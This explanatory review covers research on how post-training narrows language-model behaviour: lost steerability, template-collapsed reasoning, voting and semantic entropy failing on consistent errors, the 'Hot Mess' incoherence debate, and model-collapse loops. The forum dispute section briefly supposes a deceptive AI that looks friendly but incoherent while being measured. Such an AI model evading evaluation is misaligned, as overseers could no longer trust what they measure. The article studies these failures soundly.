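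Dierking and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among raters protects a model from collapse. They reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions, fitted a new reward model and repeated RLHF. With the weakest penalty, the model's default still favoured the majority's side on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. The reward model had learned to score that side higher on nearly every question, including most of those with reversed labels. When they reversed 45% of the labels, the reward gaps nearly vanished and the figure dropped to 70%. These results parallel the arithmetic of pooled labels, in which a modest majority becomes a near-certainty.

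### Answers in the model's own words

Training on multiple-choice questions might only teach a model to pick one kind of option. To test this, the researchers removed the options, asked for answers of a few sentences, and had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate the viewpoint of each answer from 1 to 7. A 4 is neutral, and a 7 is full agreement with the viewpoint in question.

Default collapse carried over to free-form answers, although Llama had never trained on any. After SFT, its unprompted answers moved from 4.00 to 6.09, towards the trained pole.

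The loss of steerability carried over only partly to written answers. When the prompt asked for the opposing viewpoint, the average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 after 1,314 updates, then ended at 5.12. At the 1,314-update low, the model passed the multiple-choice steering test on 0.7% of questions, so it could lean towards a view in prose while almost never choosing it from a list. GPT-4.1 mini remained steerable for longer. In a sample of 75 answers at each checkpoint, it argued well for the opposing side until the last two checkpoints.

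The free-form results also weaken the link between steerability and the KL penalty. After RLHF, steering scores fell from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5, but the model with the weakest penalty kept one of the highest scores (5.38 at β = 0.001), while a model with a much stronger penalty had nearly the lowest (4.31 at β = 0.1). The drop in free-form steerability tracked the length of training rather than β. However, around a third of the answers at each of these two β values were malformed and excluded from the averages, so the ordering may not be reliable.

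### Cannot or will not

A model that ignores a request for the opposing view may be unable to tell which answer fits that view, or it may be able to tell and still give its usual answer. The recognition test is meant to separate these cases. Its prompt matches the steering prompt except for the task, so a question counts as "won't" if the model passes recognition but fails steering, and as "can't" if it fails both.

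Most steering failures were also recognition failures, and the steering and recognition scores fell at similar rates during training. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal to defer accounts for only a small share of the decline in steering.

"Can't" may be too strong for this result. A model that could no longer match actions to principles would choose at random and pass about 25% of the time. The trained Llama models passed 11%, so on most questions they were choosing the same action whichever principle the prompt described. A strong tendency to pick the trained pole's action would produce this pattern even if the model could still identify the action that the other principle implied. The free-form answers suggest that it often could, since it would be hard to argue for a viewpoint without some ability to identify what it recommends.

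The researchers then tried to repair recognition directly. They fine-tuned the Llama models that had lost nearly all steerability, using the recognition versions of the training questions, with both poles represented equally and no steering prompts. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, above its level before any training (last row of the table), while the models still favoured the trained pole by default on 90% of questions. Free-form steering also recovered, to 6.63, although one of the twelve models produced few usable answers.

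The default stayed at 92% or more in ten runs, but fell to 74% in one and to 35% in another, where the model had learned to favour tradition and present benefits over future rewards. The letter problem also returned, with seven of the twelve models now putting less than 20% of their probability on A and B. Steerability still averaged 95% in the five models that kept at least half of their probability on those letters.

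This experiment is good evidence that the loss is easy to reverse, but weaker evidence that lost recognition caused the loss. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the improvement may partly be transfer between two closely related tasks. Recognition training also rewards the model for changing its choice whenever the principle in the prompt changes, which is most of what the steering test requires.

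Their own replication counts against the claim that losing recognition makes models hard to steer. It used Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, hold opposite majority views. Before training, the model passed recognition on 13% of the political questions and steering on 46%. After one-sided SFT, recognition rose to 33% while steerability fell to 31%. On the religious questions, recognition also rose, from 14% to 19%, while steerability fell from 42% to 32%, though that set had only 50 test questions. Recognition training still raised steerability, to 66% on politics and 78% on religion, and left the defaults at about 90%.

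Each configuration in these experiments is a single run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary with a different random seed. The training signal is also much simpler than a developer's. It concerns one value at a time and nearly always points the same way, whereas real post-training mixes many aims and includes plenty of examples in which the right answer depends on an instruction. The results show that one-sided pressure can make a model hard to steer, and that the damage need not be permanent. They do not show how much steerability any released assistant has lost. (The same paper proposes a way to control the default itself, called stance-distribution matching.)

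### Released models and in-context examples

Sorensen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of released models, testing base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families against their instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt described a task and gave examples, such as one person's earlier answers to a survey, and the model had to predict the next answer. To do well, it had to follow that person's earlier answers rather than what people usually say.

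Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what the tuned models had trained on. On eight ordinary tests of ability, with examples presented in the same way, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. So the tuned models could still use examples to work out what a task required, but they were worse at using them to override the answers they would otherwise have given.

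Tuning changed Gemma's probabilities more than its top choices. When the model predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's real answer, so the typical probability fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model was far more confident in its wrong answers.

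These comparisons cannot show which stage of post-training caused the problem. Following examples is also a slightly different skill from following explicit instructions, which instruction tuning trains directly. Sorensen's team used the best of three prompt formats for each tuned model, so a simple format mismatch is a less likely explanation. They suggest that tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to overcome, or may focus too heavily on tasks with one right answer.

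The training data may also contribute. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three instruction datasets required the model to rely on context. A model fine-tuned on them could learn to give the user's words less weight. Marking the examples that did depend on context improved performance on context-dependent tasks, which supports this explanation. The effect may also depend on how long training lasts. Goyal and colleagues, whose work Dierking and colleagues review, found that during instruction fine-tuning, models at first rely more on supplied information that contradicts memorised facts, and later rely on it less.

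### Reasoning that would fit any problem

The Llama models that had lost their steerability still responded to the scenario in the prompt. They found the action at the trained pole even when the scenario was unfamiliar, but the principle they had been told to follow no longer affected them. Wang and colleagues studied a more basic failure, in which a model's reasoning stops depending on the problem.

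The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, as agents. In one task, Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent writes some reasoning before each action. X is everything in the model's context before it writes this reasoning, and Z is the reasoning itself. Pooled variety is the sum of H(Z|X) and I(X;Z), and each of these can be high or low, which gives four regimes.

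| | Reasoning depends on the input (high I(X;Z)) | Reasoning ignores the input (low I(X;Z)) |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies for the same input (high H(Z\|X))** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Hardly varies for the same input (low H(Z\|X))** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

The researchers want diverse reasoning. Compressed reasoning is more rigid than they would like, but it still changes with the problem, and it may be healthy convergence when a task has one best method. In low-entropy collapse, the agent writes nearly the same thing every time, which entropy monitoring will detect.

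Template collapse is harder to spot. An agent might write, in a hundred different wordings, that it should study the board, avoid trapping a box and choose a safe move. The varied wording keeps entropy high, but the agent never mentions where the boxes are, so each of these texts would suit any board.

In the unfiltered training runs, measured responsiveness fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Format checks did not reveal the problem either, since some runs produced almost perfectly formatted output that depended very little on the input. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments. The researchers treat this as a sign of template collapse, but it is not specific to collapse. Length also fell in a Sokoban run that used their remedy, and a model may write less because it has become more efficient.

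*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that in machine translation, reasoning trained with reinforcement learning alone soon turned into shallow, repetitive templates. Across 15 subject areas, the average similarity between reasoning texts was 0.89, compared with 0.51 under the paper's training method. High similarity across different texts suggests that the reasoning depends only weakly on the input. Distinguishing template collapse from low-entropy collapse would also require measuring how much the reasoning varies for the *same* input.

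### A retrieval test for responsiveness

Nobody can calculate I(X;Z) exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by testing whether a piece of reasoning reveals which prompt it came from.

1. Take a batch of prompts and have the model write several reasoning texts for each one.
2. Pair every text with every prompt in the batch, and use the model to calculate how probable the text would be after that prompt.
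3. For each text, pick the prompt that makes it most probable.
4. Count how often that is the prompt from which the text really came.

Text that says the box is one square left of the target is much more probable after a board where that is true, while a remark about choosing a safe move is about equally probable after any board. With 64 prompts, reasoning that does not depend on the input is matched to the right prompt 1 time in 64, or 1.56%. The main experiments used only eight prompts per batch, so chance was 12.5%.

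A continuous version of the measure takes the log-probability per token of a reasoning text given its own prompt and subtracts the log-probability per token of the same text under an equal mixture of all the prompts in the batch. The difference approaches zero when the reasoning fits every prompt equally well. Both versions reuse texts already produced during training and need no second model.

The retrieval test shows that an agent's reasoning contains information about the problem, but not that the agent uses that information to decide anything. An agent that copied out the board and then added a stock remark would score very well, because the copied part identifies the prompt.

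The researchers compared how well these measures and entropy tracked task success across runs with different strengths of regularisation and filtering. The best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance.

A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest, so the measure is better for flagging possible problems than for choosing between models. Some individual runs break the pattern. In one set of Sokoban experiments, a run whose training prompts were selected by the length of the reasoning had a retrieval accuracy of 91%, but it solved only 16% of puzzles and later collapsed. The run with the highest success rate, 45%, had a retrieval accuracy of 36%.

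### Why weak reward differences favour templates

Wang and colleagues begin their explanation with the two parts of each training update. The task part favours attempts with above-average rewards. The regularisation part comes from the KL penalty and any entropy bonus, and does not depend on which attempts succeeded.

When all the attempts at a problem earn about the same reward, there is little for the task part to reinforce. Take 16 attempts with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If eight succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5. If one succeeds, it is about 0.24, and if none does, it is zero. The researchers prove that this spread limits the size of the task part:

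‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ C · √Var(R | x)

Here g_task(x) is the task part of the update for prompt x, R is the reward, and C depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. The regularisation part has no such limit. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task part grew with the variance while the regularisation part stayed flat. On prompts with almost no variance, the update therefore came mostly from regularisation and random noise, neither of which carries information about how to solve the task. GRPO can make the noise worse because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in reward.

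An experiment supports the first half of this account. The researchers sorted Sokoban prompts by reward variance, divided them into quarters and trained a separate model on each quarter.

| Prompts used for training | Task success | Responsiveness measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
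| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Responsiveness fell with each step down, and success roughly halved between the second and third quarters. The best and worst runs had similar entropy, so an observer tracking entropy would have had no warning.

The second half, in which regularisation erases the differences between prompts, is less convincing for the KL penalty than for an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus rewards variation regardless of its content, whereas a KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a policy close enough to its reference has nearly the same mutual information as the reference. A strong KL penalty should therefore preserve the model's initial responsiveness, though it will not add any.

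### Filtering prompts by reward variance

If prompts with uniform rewards cause the harm, leaving them out of the update should help. The researchers rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and train only on the highest-ranked ones, keeping enough to account for 90% of the batch's total variance. In one Sokoban experiment, this filter kept an average of 3.2 of 8 prompts. It needs no extra attempts, and it cut the time per training step by 26% to 41% because fewer examples entered the update.

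With PPO and Qwen2.5-3B, the best success rate during training changed as follows.

| Task | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics problems) | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Across other algorithms, models and kinds of input, filtering raised the success rate in 27 of 36 combinations and lowered it in 8. Most of the losses were about one percentage point or less, but success fell by 3 points with GRPO on FrozenLake. The gains were largest where the original model did poorly. A model that already solves 98% of Countdown problems has little room to improve. The size of the gain is uncertain, because in another Sokoban experiment the same model succeeded 38% of the time with the filter and 17% without it.

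In that second experiment, retrieval accuracy rose from 54% to 84% while entropy fell from 2.76 to 1.64. Filtering made the reasoning vary less for each board and depend much more on which board it was.

The filter helps only if reward variance reflects the agent's actions. When the researchers made movement on FrozenLake more random, filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% and above, where luck produced most of the variance. Reward variance must also differ across prompts. In two settings where it was very uneven, filtering raised success by 3.2 and 4.6 points. In another, where nearly all the prompts had similar variance, the filter discarded useful data and success fell by 5 points.

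In one comparison that does not fit the theory, performance improved but the model became less responsive to its input. Instead of dropping whole prompts, the researchers kept every prompt but trained on only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the responsiveness measure dropped from 0.83 to 0.20.

Filtering by variance is designed to keep reasoning responsive, but it could also speed up the loss of solutions that are already rare. With rewards of 0 and 1, variance is highest for problems that the model solves half the time. A problem that it solves once in 16 attempts has about a quarter of that variance, so the filter will often discard it. Yuan and colleagues' remedy for overtraining instead gives such problems the most weight.

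### How an entropy bonus can hide the problem

Developers who see entropy falling often add an entropy bonus, but this can make the model less responsive to its prompts. Responsiveness, measured as the mutual information between prompts and outputs, equals the entropy of outputs pooled across all prompts minus the average entropy of outputs within each prompt. It therefore falls whenever the bonus raises within-prompt entropy more than pooled entropy.

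In the earlier example of four prompts, each with its own fixed answer, pooled variety and responsiveness are both 2 bits. Suppose a bonus leads the model to give the usual answer half the time and to pick at random from all four answers otherwise. Within-input diversity rises from 0 to about 1.55 bits. Pooled variety is still 2 bits, because each answer is as common overall as before. Responsiveness falls to 0.45 bits, so the answer reveals less than a quarter as much about the prompt as before, even though neither entropy figure has fallen.

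Wang and colleagues prove a more general version. If a share α of a model's reasoning comes from a template that ignores the prompt, mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) times its earlier value. In the example, α is one half, so the upper bound is 1 bit, and the actual value is lower.

In their Sokoban runs, choosing the model with higher entropy would have meant choosing the worse one. When the researchers trained on the prompts with the lowest reward variance, entropy was 5.31 and retrieval accuracy was 47%. When they trained on those with the highest variance, entropy was only 1.47, but retrieval accuracy was 89% and success rose from 29% to 44%.

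The evidence on entropy bonuses is mixed. Varying the strength of the bonus changed entropy much more than responsiveness, and pushing entropy too high made training unstable. In another comparison, runs with added entropy regularisation kept their responsiveness steady, while the unfiltered baseline lost responsiveness. A bonus therefore does not always make reasoning less dependent on the problem. But it does raise entropy, which developers monitor, so steady entropy in a run with a bonus is poor evidence that the reasoning still depends on the input.

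## When repeated answers agree and are wrong

People who cannot check a model's answer often ask again and trust the answer if it repeats. If the answers differ, they take the most common one or look further. Many programs do the same automatically. The method works only if the model's mistakes differ from one another, but a model that has narrowed onto a wrong answer will keep repeating it.

If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, ten retries have less than a 10% chance of producing anything else. This failure is harder to notice with voting and automatic error detection, because both use repetition as evidence that the answer is right.

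### What a vote needs

The usual form of voting, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from self-consistency on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and attributes the gain to reasoning paths that fail at different points.

To see how much agreement weakens a vote, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average of n scores is the share of right answers. Suppose each score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

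variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The average of 16 independent answers has a variance of 0.0625σ², a sixteenth of the variance of a single answer. If the correlation ρ between answers is 0.8, the variance is 0.8125σ², so the 16 answers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Sampling more answers hardly helps, because the variance never falls below 0.8σ². *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) expresses the same relation as an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), by which eight votes at ρ = 0.3 count as 2.6.

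A program draws each sample independently, so the samples are correlated only across questions. An easy question makes all 16 answers likely to be right, and a question built on a popular misconception makes them all likely to be wrong. If a model gets the same 70% of questions right every time and the other 30% wrong every time, ρ is 1 and voting changes nothing.

A large vote on a question succeeds if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model is right in 35% of its attempts. The vote will almost always be right if thirteen different wrong answers share the other 65% equally, at 5% each, but it will almost always be wrong if one wrong answer has 45%.

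In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared single answers with a vote among 64 answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses, because voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points on a question that a model gets right 20% of the time but can raise it by up to 45 points on one that it gets right 55% of the time.

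Agreement among a model's samples did not show whether their most common answer was right. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, and Llama's only 28.6%, which is close to chance. Both are small models and the questions were very hard, so these rates may overstate the problem for stronger models.

Nitarach tried to make the errors differ between votes by prompting the model to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. On AIMO 3, a contest of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 over 21 runs when all eight votes used the same prompt. Three mixtures of prompts, each run once, scored 40, 40 and 38. The same-prompt scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, so these results show only that mixing prompts had no large benefit. They don't establish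 Nitarach's conclusion that more diverse prompts make performance worse.

The contest's hosts estimated that the same model would solve about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers that lost the vote. Some of the gap must also come from comparing 20 attempts with eight.

### Semantic entropy

Disagreement among a model's repeated answers can also suggest uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, and *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, explains how to calculate it.

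1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare them in pairs with a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Put two answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other.
3. Work out the share of the answers in each cluster.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares.

Semantic entropy measures how answers are spread across distinct meanings rather than wordings. If ten answers split six to four between two meanings, their semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

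*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model was asked a mathematics question. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low and did not flag the error, although the network's internal state still showed signs of uncertainty.

### A study of homogenised answers

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tried to measure how often this happens by sampling ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. On those questions, detection based on sampling had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, while token entropy, the average uncertainty over the next token within a single answer, had an AUROC of 0.603. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one.

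The 0.500 follows from every question having only one cluster. Semantic entropy is then zero for every question, and a detector that gives everything the same score is at chance by definition. The 0.603 is an experimental result, but a weak one, because a detector at that level puts a right and a wrong answer in the correct order only about three times in five.

Liu also compared models on the first 200 questions.

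| Model | Questions with one cluster |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruct | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT and DPO | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 1.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% |

The two Qwen3-14B models differ mainly in their post-training, and Liu compressed both to the same numerical precision. The gap between them is therefore good evidence that post-training made Qwen3-14B's answers more alike. The other rows suggest that an effect this large is unusual.

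The paper is less convincing when it attributes the collapse to DPO. In the Zephyr series, the one-cluster rate rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO, or from zero questions to three and then eight. The average number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01.

The clustering method is a bigger problem because it compares spelling, not meaning. Liu's main measure merges two answers if they share at least 40% of their distinct pairs of adjacent characters. It would merge "it is safe" and "it is not safe", which share 9 of 12 pairs. The standard method merges two answers if each follows from the other. When Liu applied it to the 200 questions, the one-cluster rate was between 6% and 9%, compared with 28.5% for the same answers under the main measure. Another method, based on sentence embeddings, raised the rate for the full set from 40%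 to 79%.

Under the standard method, more than 90% of the questions had several clusters, but semantic entropy still scored only about 0.51. Complete agreement therefore can't be the only reason it failed. The standard method may have put paraphrases of the same answer in different clusters, which would also weaken the signal.

One of the paper's robustness checks can't be right as described. Liu reports that the one-cluster rate rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required for merging increases from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can only split clusters, so the rate should fall.

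The one-cluster rate also depends on answer length. The main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. Raising the limit to 200 reduced the rate from 32% to 8% on a sample of 50 questions. Short answers have less room to differ, and character overlap also tends to fall as texts grow longer.

No one seems to have independently replicated the 40% figure. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide the closest separate evidence in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They used the standard clustering method to compare answers by meaning, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples matched the model's wrong default answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

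For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors and 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones. The low score again follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. But other detectors also did worse on these errors. A classifier that used the model's internal state dropped from 0.92 to 0.79, so self-consistent errors are harder to detect even with a method that doesn't rely on agreement between answers. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether post-training caused the errors.

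### Errors that scatter

*The Hot Mess of AI* found that longer reasoning increases the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs, which seems to conflict with the idea that models repeat the same wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 samples of each.

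Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Errors were more scattered in the longer attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. In an artificial task where small networks learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

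Averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as the formula for independent answers predicts, but left bias unchanged. Averaging more answers therefore doesn't correct an error that the model repeats.

The ratio of variance to total error can be misleading, however. Hägele and colleagues calculated it in several ways and got similar results. The squared-error version, which is easy to calculate by hand, represents each answer to a four-option question as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others.

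| How the model answers | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses evenly among all four | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong option | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise one wrong option | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most "incoherent" model in the table is also the most accurate, and its mistakes are all identical. A high incoherence score means that a model makes errors in some runs and not others, even if its wrong answers are always the same.

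### The dispute over the paper's conclusions

RobertM (2026) raised a similar objection in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as almost wholly incoherent, but this would not show whether it could pursue a harmful goal competently.

RobertM also objected to the abstract's emphasis on settings in which larger models were more incoherent. In most experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as model size increased. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. RobertM was harsher about the accompanying blog article, which presented the results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of unintended goals. RobertM accepted that the paper could fairly have reported that models were more incoherent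 on longer tasks.

One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing with some of these points. The author said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions.

The later version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised blog article by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. But the paper's abstract still says that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and still predicts accidents rather than consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

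Some commenters defended the link to alignment. One argued that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail in consistent ways, so scattered failures are at least weak evidence against that danger. RobertM replied that a deceptive system could look friendly but incoherent while being measured. The experiments used tasks with known right answers and did not test for hidden goals, so they can't settle the disagreement.

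*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about reasoning length. On many questions, a long argument can plausibly justify more of the options than a short one. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This is a fair objection to the claim that longer reasoning *causes* the variation, but the correlation would remain and would still help predict where voting works.

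### How both findings can hold

The kind of task explains much of the difference. TruthfulQA asks short questions about popular misconceptions, so a model may go wrong in a single step of recall and make the same mistake each time. In a long calculation or programming task, errors can occur at many steps. If each of 40 steps has an independent 2% chance of a random error, about 55% of attempts will contain at least one, and two failed attempts will usually go wrong at different steps.

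Liu's own results fit this account. Token entropy scored 0.724 at detecting errors on GSM8K, against 0.599 on all of TruthfulQA, so the mathematical errors came with more visible uncertainty. But response length alone scored 0.849 on GSM8K, and adding token entropy barely improved that score.

Reasoning can also make wrong answers more alike, so the task cannot be the whole explanation. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, so each size had the same weights in both modes. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times, and Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched.

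Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. The match rate rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and from 59% to 77% for the 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which changed the set of problems they got wrong. When Althoubi looked only at problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the match rate still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

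Voting did not become less useful overall, because repeated errors affected fewer problems. The share of problems on which a model was right less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across the study's eight models, voting on MATH-500 removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

The two studies also measured different things. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and counted matches among wrong answers only. Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning, and their measure includes switches between right and wrong answers. The last row of the table above fits both descriptions, because the model's wrong answers always match, yet 90% of its error is variance.

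When repeated answers share the same error, giving more weight to confident answers does not correct it. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none significantly improved on a plain majority vote. The weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the plain majority.

A second model may help more if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's internal state to their classifier raised its score on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. But models from different developers can share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model,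 even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

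## What happens when a model's output becomes its next input

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own samples within one run, but a model's output can also return through longer loops. A wrong answer that a model keeps repeating may enter a successor's training data, or appear on a web page that the same model later retrieves into its prompt. The second loop can occur even if the model's weights never change.

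### How chance removes answers

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates the simplest case with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times, then make a new die whose probabilities match the frequencies in those rolls. Each face has about a 16% chance of not appearing in the ten rolls, and a face that doesn't appear can never come up on the new die. On average, one round removes about one of the six faces, even without any preference among them.

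Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate how quickly variety disappears this way. They use Gini–Simpson diversity, V = 1 − Σ p_i², which is the probability that two independent draws give different answers. Suppose a model generates N answers and the next model reproduces their frequencies exactly. Two draws from the new model have a 1/N chance of copying the same item in the sample, in which case they match. Otherwise they copy two separate items, which differ with probability V. So after one round

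expected V = (1 − 1/N) · (previous V)

With N = 10, expected diversity halves in about 7 rounds, and with N = 100 in about 69. With a million samples it would take about 693,000 rounds, so a large dataset almost removes the problem for common answers. Rare answers are easier to lose, since one that makes up a millionth of the output has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples. Losing it would hardly change V.

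If the loop continues with a fixed sample size and no outside data, only one answer eventually remains. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the probability that a particular answer survives equals its original share. Averaging over many such loops would therefore recover the original distribution, even though each loop ends with a single answer.

Imitation alone does not cause this loss. Zenil and colleagues point out that, with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, a model trained to imitate its own output would not change. It would keep its variety, but it would not improve either.

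### How selection compounds

Most real loops also select some outputs over others. One round of training with a KL penalty ideally multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/β), where R is its reward, and then rescales. If the trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round, the same factor applies again. After n rounds the result is

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(n · R(y) / β)

Fifty rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with β fifty times smaller. The table follows two answers that start out equally likely, with β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.1.

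| Rounds | How many times as likely the better answer is | Share of the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 26.9% |
| 50 | 148 | 0.67% |
| 100 | 22,026 | 0.0045% |

The ratio would have stayed at 1.1 if every round had used the original model as its reference. Each round changes the model very little, so a developer who compared it only with the previous round's model would see nothing alarming.

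People can do the selecting without training anything. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) cites theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues (2024), who found that repeatedly retraining on curated outputs amounts to optimising for the curators' preferences. Suppose users see two drafts and publish one, the next model trains on what they published, and users choose style A 55% of the time when the drafts differ in style. If the styles start out equally common, A makes up about 99.4% of the output after fifty rounds.

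Selection leaves exact ties alone, but with finite samples, chance will still remove one of two equally good answers in the end.

### Model collapse and the replies

Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained on earlier models' output lose rare data. This effect became widely known as "model collapse" in 2024 through their paper in *Nature*. Their experiments included the language model OPT. Xie and Hu list three sources of error in such loops: finite samples, models that cannot fully represent the data, and training that does not find the best fit. Larger samples directly reduce only the first.

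The main reply is that the harshest version of the experiment replaces the previous training set with each generation's output, whereas text on the web mostly accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In linear regression, the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data are replaced, but stays below a fixed limit if they accumulate.

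Suppose the noise in one batch of data adds one unit of squared error to a model fitted on that batch. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds another full unit. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the pool, so its noise moves the fit 1/n as far and adds 1/n² units. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units.

| Data for each new model | Error after 50 generations | With unlimited generations |
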